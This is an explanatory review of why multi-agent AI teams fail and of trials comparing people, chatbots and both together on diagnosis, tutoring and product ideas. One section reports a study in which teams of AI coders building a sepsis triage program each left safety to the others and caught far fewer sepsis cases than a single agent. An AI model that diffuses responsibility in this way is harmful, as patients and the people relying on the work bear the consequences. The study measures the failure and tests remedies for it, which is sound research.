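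How common each type of failure is also depends on how a team works. Ignoring another agent's input made up 0.2% of failures in the original count. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied an agent that fixes software with advice from a stronger model, and found that ignoring input was a substantial source of failure when the agent didn't choose when to ask. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that three of the 14 types, including repeated steps, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context and works for a different person or company.

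A builder looking for faults outside the conversation needs a broader list. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) lists 65 types, drawn partly from problems that developers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 63% of the GitHub failures had no equivalent in Cemri and colleagues' list, although that list divides coordination failures more finely. A builder can also derive a list from a team's own records, as *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) does. Its method produced 13 role-specific types for one team and none for a simple pair of solver and checker.

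### How much of the effort counted

A team can succeed while most of its members do nothing useful. To measure this, Shu and colleagues devised Causal Collaboration Effectiveness, or CCE:

CCE = contributing actions / all actions by all agents.

A contributing action is one that achieved the goal or helped make another contributing action possible. To find these actions, a model starts with the one that completed the task and works backward round by round, labeling each earlier action as contributing or not.

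Suppose three agents have to make a magic staff. The actions in bold contributed.

| Round | Lumberjack | Woodworker | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Cuts logs** | Says hello | Asks for the sticks |
| 2 | **Gives the logs to the woodworker** | **Makes sticks** | Waits |
| 3 | Cuts more logs | **Gives the sticks to the wizard** | **Makes the staff** |

The staff needed the sticks, the woodworker needed the logs to make the sticks, and the lumberjack had to cut the logs first. Five of nine actions contributed, so CCE is 5/9, or 0.56. The same calculation for each agent gives 2/3 for the lumberjack, 2/3 for the woodworker and 1/3 for the wizard.

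But this team couldn't have finished faster, because the steps depend on each other and each agent acts once per round. A low score can therefore come from the required order of the steps rather than from poor teamwork.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average CCE, 0.320, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its actions contributed. But they score every failed task as zero, and Gemini failed 48% of its tasks. It averaged 0.609 on the tasks it solved. The four models are also small or fairly old, so stronger ones may do better.

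CCE can't show what went wrong in a failed run, because a failed run scores zero by definition. A builder can use CCE to find roles that add little in successful runs, or to trace back from a partial goal that a failed run reached. The model's judgments are reasonably reliable. A person who labeled 84 actions agreed with it on 69, and three different judge models ranked the teams in the same order.

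Shu and colleagues also sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini's runs. The largest group, 38%, was out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

### When each agent leaves safety to the others

Some failures leave no obvious error in the record because every agent does its assigned part. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026) that teams were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026).

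In one of their tasks, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27, which costs at least

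(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

No program can meet both goals, so the agents have to choose how much to favor safety. The researchers used a single agent's choice as the standard.

Teams running on Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will handle another.

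The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. They had a model read the sepsis records and note whether any agent ran the whole program on real data, whether any agent saw it miss patients, and whether any agent then tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for those three behaviors. The behaviors explain most of the gap statistically, but this doesn't prove they caused it, because the researchers only observed them and didn't assign them. In the news task, the behaviors explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance.

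Developers also train agents to stay within their assigned part, and rewriting other agents' work can cause harm of its own. So the researchers tried changes to the team. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in points out of 100.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification, written by the manager before dividing the work | 15.2 | 5.3 |
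| One coder as safety lead, free to edit any file | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Both the specification and the lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the specification with the lead was the most reliable fix. The lead alone worked well on sepsis but barely helped on news, while the specification alone gave modest gains on both. The specification didn't make agents test more, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Group chat helped some models but not others.

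Review by other coders, dedicated agents or the manager didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, and it left no single agent in charge of safety.

In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams again did worse than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead did better than the single agent. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and a single agent was smaller. All five are Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

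### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team fails, and so does one agent | The model can't do the task, or the instructions are unclear | Give one agent all the facts and the full budget | A stronger model or clearer instructions |
| One agent succeeds where the team fails | The split hides information, or the parts don't fit | Give every agent the full task description and rerun | Fewer agents, or one that assembles and tests the whole |
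| Results are the same with messages off | Messages arrive too late, or the recipients don't act on them | Check what each recipient did next | Requests for specific actions, and a check for messages before committing |
| The team recovers when a program plays one partner | That agent can't or won't do its part | Script each role in turn | A written procedure, or another model in that role |
| Agents repeat steps or ask for finished work | They have an outdated picture of each other's progress | Count out-of-date messages | A shared status list and a clear rule for stopping |
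| One agent's actions rarely contribute | The role is unnecessary, or it waits on others | Trace back from the goal in successful runs | Remove the role or give it independent work |
| Reviewers approve work that turns out wrong | They check the parts and not the goal | Run the finished product against the original request | A final check against that request |
| Every part works, but the whole does harm | Each agent leaves safety to the others | Search the record for a full test on real data, and for what followed a bad result | A safety lead who can change anything, plus a written specification |

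## Testing whether people do better with a chatbot

A team of agents can avoid all of these faults and still not help the person it works for. To find out whether a chatbot helps people, researchers have to run a trial in which people do the same tasks with and without it. They learn much more if the chatbot also does the tasks alone, but most trials leave that out.

### Augmentation and synergy

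Let H be the average score of people working alone, A the chatbot's score alone, and T the score of people and the chatbot together. Then

augmentation = T − H,

synergy = T − max(H, A),

where max(H, A) is the higher of the two separate scores. Both terms come from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*

To measure synergy, a trial needs three arms, or groups working under different conditions: people alone, the chatbot alone, and both together. Without the chatbot-alone arm, A is unknown, so the trial can't show synergy. It can still rule synergy out if the chatbot doesn't raise people's scores, because max(H, A) is never lower than H, so synergy is never larger than augmentation. Without the people-alone arm, H is unknown, and a pair that beats the chatbot may still do worse than the person would have done alone.

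The right measure depends on the decision being made. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital needs to know whether a chatbot improves the doctor's work, which is augmentation. Someone who could hand the whole job to the chatbot needs to know whether the person and chatbot together do better than the stronger of the two alone, which is synergy. Neither measure covers what people can still do once the chatbot is gone, or how a chatbot changes the way members of a group treat each other.

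Researchers who compare trials with different scoring scales use a standardized difference, Hedges' *g*:

g = (average of one arm − average of the other) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for small samples. If people with a chatbot average 70 and people alone average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then *g* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *g*, a simple trial needs about 16/g² people in each arm, which is 64 people for a medium effect and 400 for a small one.

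Small trials also understate synergy slightly, because the pair is compared with whichever did better alone, and chance tends to inflate that score. Suppose people and the chatbot are equally good, and each measured average has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measured averages will then exceed the true value by about 1.7 points on average.

### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and classify images of birds. The AI gave a prediction for each item but did not converse. It was equally accurate on both tasks, which also used the same interface and pool of participants.

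| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people more with the reviews, but they would have done even better by accepting all of its answers. A trial without the AI-alone arm would therefore have ranked these tasks in the wrong order.

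A rough calculation can estimate how often people settled disagreements with the AI correctly. It assumes that each item has two possible answers, that the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, and that people keep any answer the AI agrees with. With the reviews, the two would disagree on about 48% of items, and the final score of 69% implies that people settled 60% of those disagreements correctly. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have settled 69% of the disagreements correctly. By the same calculation, people settled 86% of disagreements about the birds correctly, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

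This fits the explanation Vaccaro and colleagues propose, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

### The evidence from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. They found 106 in 74 papers, and many had several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. Their meta-analysis, which combines the results into averages, found augmentation but no synergy:

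| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

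People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be zero, but the difference in gain between creation and decision tasks is too large to be explained by chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally than decision tasks, since a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then had the last word, so one partner's work mostly duplicated the other's. Only three experiments gave the two partners separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

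The results varied greatly, and nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average doesn't reliably predict how any particular tool will perform. Designers often have the AI explain its answer or state its confidence, but neither feature made a significant difference. The analysis leaves out tasks that a person and an AI can do only together, because there are no separate scores to compare.

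### Has generative AI changed the pattern?

Few of those experiments used chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using agents to search for studies, read them and extract the data. The version of October 26 covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost all from studies that the first analysis didn't include.

People with AI again did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). This average loss is larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap. Without eight outlying experiments it shrinks to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

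Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone and so could detect synergy, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. The augmentation estimate of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished.

Pairs did better on both measures when they divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks, and this is the only feature that the paper links to greater synergy. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. Both findings compare experiments that differ in many ways, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of features they tested, so neither finding shows what would happen if a builder changed one feature.

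An automated review can also misread papers. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, and an agent from another model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text. They regard these checks as a sanity test. The review excludes work that hasn't passed peer review, which probably tilts it toward older models.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of doctors working with chatbots, similarly found that doctors with a chatbot did not consistently beat the chatbot alone in trials that compared doctors alone, the chatbot alone and the two together. Chatbots improved the quality of medical documentation, but about 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors.

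### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran a one-day workshop with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges, who didn't know who had used the chatbot, rated the 550 resulting proposals.

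| Condition | Quality, compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with the chatbot did about as well as two people without it. The chatbot also made up for missing expertise. Without it, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used the chatbot.

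In the trial, people working alone clearly did better with the chatbot than without it. For pairs, the chatbot added only about 0.15, which could be chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with the chatbot were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, at about 15% compared with 6% for people working alone without it, but their lead over pairs without the chatbot and people working alone with it could also be chance.

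The trial couldn't detect synergy, because no arm had GPT-4 write proposals by itself. The missing arm matters more than usual because many participants kept over three-quarters of the chatbot's sentences in their final proposal. GPT-4 alone might have scored nearly as well, or it might have done much worse without the participants' knowledge of the business.

Choosing which idea to develop went better without the chatbot. Each person or pair first wrote five ideas and then chose one. Pairs without the chatbot picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for pairs with it. But the chatbot had improved all five ideas enough that the chosen one was still better on average.

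### Advertisements made with a person or an agent

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) tested an AI agent that could edit the shared work. The researchers randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each team had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose or generate images and send messages, but only people could submit an ad.

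People working with an agent each submitted 50% more ads than people working with another person. Human pairs still made more ads in total because each pair had two workers. Outside raters scored the text of the human-agent ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-agent ads were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, which showed them nearly five million times, the human-agent ads and the human-pair ads performed about equally well.

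This trial can't measure synergy or, strictly speaking, augmentation. As Ju and Aral point out, nobody worked alone, so the trial only compares two kinds of partner. It can help a manager decide whether to pair an employee with an agent or a colleague, but not whether the employee needs a partner.

### Doctors' diagnoses

The medical trials come closest to the full design. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, about half were still in training, and each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

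Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points (interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It outscored doctors without it by an estimated 16 points, with a wide interval from 2 to 30.

The doctors gained almost nothing from access to a chatbot that scored far higher than they did. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) started from this result and tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to diagnose cases jointly with a clinician. Seventy clinicians took part. The clinician and the chatbot each assessed the case independently, and the chatbot then summarized where they agreed and disagreed.

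| Trial | Doctors with usual sources | GPT-4 alone | Doctors with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 90% | 85% if GPT-4 gave its opinion first, 82% if second |

The second design produced clear augmentation of 7 to 10 points but no synergy, although the gap between the clinicians and GPT-4 alone was small enough to be due to chance. The two trials used different cases and doctors, so we can't be sure that the new instructions caused the improvement from 76% to 82% or 85%.

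Doctors also did better with a chatbot when the questions had no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

All three trials could have detected synergy, but none did. They used written cases that already contained the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic has to get those facts from the patient, and may have more to add in that part of the job.

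### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people who weren't doctors. They asked them what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do, such as staying at home or going to hospital. Some got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked.

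When the researchers gave the scenarios to the models directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. They did no better than the people who looked for help elsewhere.

This trial could also detect synergy, and it found neither synergy nor augmentation. Its control group wasn't quite working alone, since people could use a search engine, but that is the realistic alternative to a chatbot. Better models have since replaced the ones tested, but better medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily have helped these users, because the tested models could already identify nearly all of the conditions.

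### Tutors with an assistant

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied online mathematics tutoring by text chat for pupils aged roughly 8 to 12 in the southern United States. The chatbot works with the tutor but is meant to benefit the pupil. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to get three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or ignore them. The researchers based the suggestions on how experienced teachers reason about such mistakes.

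In a randomized trial, about half of 783 tutors received the tool. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils in 4,136 sessions, and each lesson ended with a short test that pupils had to pass before moving on. The pass rate was 62% with ordinary tutors and 66% with tutors who had the tool. The gain was largest for tutors with the lowest ratings before the trial, whose pupils' pass rate was 56% without the tool and 65% with it, about the same as for better-rated tutors. The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year.

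Those figures count every session with a tutor who had the tool, whether or not the tutor used it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in roughly three sessions in ten. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise. The trial found no significant gain on the end-of-year mathematics test, but it lasted only about two months, and pupils switched between tutors with and without the tool.

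The trial shows augmentation but can't detect synergy, because no pupils learned from the chatbot directly. A third arm in which pupils did so would be feasible, since the Harvard physics students described earlier learned well from an AI tutor at home. Young pupils who have fallen behind may need a person more than Harvard students do, and the third arm would show how much they need one.

### Pairs that beat both partners

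In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found synergy on decision tasks, even though pairs lost on average on such tasks in the 2024 meta-analysis. They analyzed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others while chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are augmentation by the definitions above. Adding them to the score people got alone gives about 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama, so synergy by the stricter definition was roughly 8 points with GPT-4o and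 16 with Llama.

On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, the pairs scored 4.6 points (0.9 to 8.1) higher than they would have by always trusting the more accurate partner for that question, so they did more than choose the better of two answers.

Riedl and Weidmann also asked whether working with a chatbot is a separate skill. In simplified form, their model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

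where *p* is the chance of a right answer. Each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with the chatbot. If the two were the same skill, people's rankings would stay the same. In fact the correlation was only 0.34, though it rose to 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone and whose ability was therefore easier to measure. People who did worst alone gained most, and the spread of abilities shrank by 59%.

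To see why their pairs did so well, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people got an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. Those pairs also did better on average than either partner alone, but only because people followed the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without AI. In Riedl and Weidmann's own experiment, where people could talk with the chatbot, they did better than alone even on questions the chatbot couldn't answer by itself.

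The doctors in the first diagnosis trial could also converse with GPT-4, so conversation can't be the whole explanation. But it lets people find out how the chatbot reached an answer, which one-way advice doesn't.

### Why pairs gain or lose

When the chatbot is the stronger partner, people can match its score by copying its answers. If a pair scores lower than the chatbot alone, either the person rejected correct answers, or their questions led the chatbot to give worse answers than it would have given to the full problem.

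Overreliance, or accepting wrong advice, can't explain the doctors' results, because they would have scored about 92% if they had accepted everything GPT-4 wrote when it was given the full case. Overreliance does explain losses on particular questions, such as those the AI got wrong in the one-way advice experiment. It may also be part of why people with the chatbot at Procter & Gamble were worse at picking their best idea. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest this happened because chatbots tend to affirm ideas that a coworker would question, or because people know an idea less well if they didn't develop it themselves, but their trial didn't test either explanation.

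Evidence that people ignore correct advice is stronger. In the study by Riedl and Weidmann, people with GPT-4o changed a right answer to a wrong one 8.6% of the time, and in most of those cases the chatbot's advice had been correct. In the trial with the public, the models' replies included a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but far fewer people included one in their final answer. The idea that the doctors rejected correct suggestions is only a hypothesis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the doctors' trial didn't measure why GPT-4's advantage disappeared.

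Poor questions probably also hurt members of the public, who often left out symptoms that the models needed. A doctor would have asked about them. The models could have done so too, but they mostly answered the question as it stood, so the failure was partly the chatbot's.

It's less clear that teaching people to write better prompts would fix the problem. At Procter & Gamble, everyone with the chatbot got an hour of training and a list of suggested prompts. Only 38% used the suggestions, and they did no better than the rest. In the second diagnosis trial, the chatbot's instructions took the place of a good prompt, and clinicians gained 7 to 10 points. That design also showed clinicians where they and GPT-4 disagreed, so it may have reduced both poor questions and ignored advice.

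The most directly tested explanation is skill at modeling the partner. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for signs of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. For example, a person might supply a fact that the chatbot couldn't have known. People whose messages showed more theory of mind got better answers from the chatbot and gained more from working with it, but the ratings didn't clearly predict how well people did alone. People also got better answers on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than usual, so differences in experience with chatbots can't fully explain the link.

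The relationship is weak, however, with a correlation of 0.22 between the ratings and the part of collaborative skill that doesn't depend on solo ability. It is also observational, and a message that gives the chatbot the right facts is better whether or not its writer was thinking about what the chatbot knew. Ju and Aral found something similar in their advertising teams, where people who sent their agent more instructions and plans, and less small talk, made better ads. In human pairs, small talk was associated with higher output. Those teams chose their own style, so a trial would have to assign people to different styles to show that style causes the difference.

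People may also get better at judging when to trust the AI if they find out how often it is right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 370 effect sizes from the first meta-analysis and found more promising results in experiments that gave people both an explanation of the AI's answer and feedback on whether the final answer was correct. Hardly any of the trials above gave people this feedback as they worked. A new trial could tell half its participants the right answer after each task, then compare how the two halves settle later disagreements with the chatbot.
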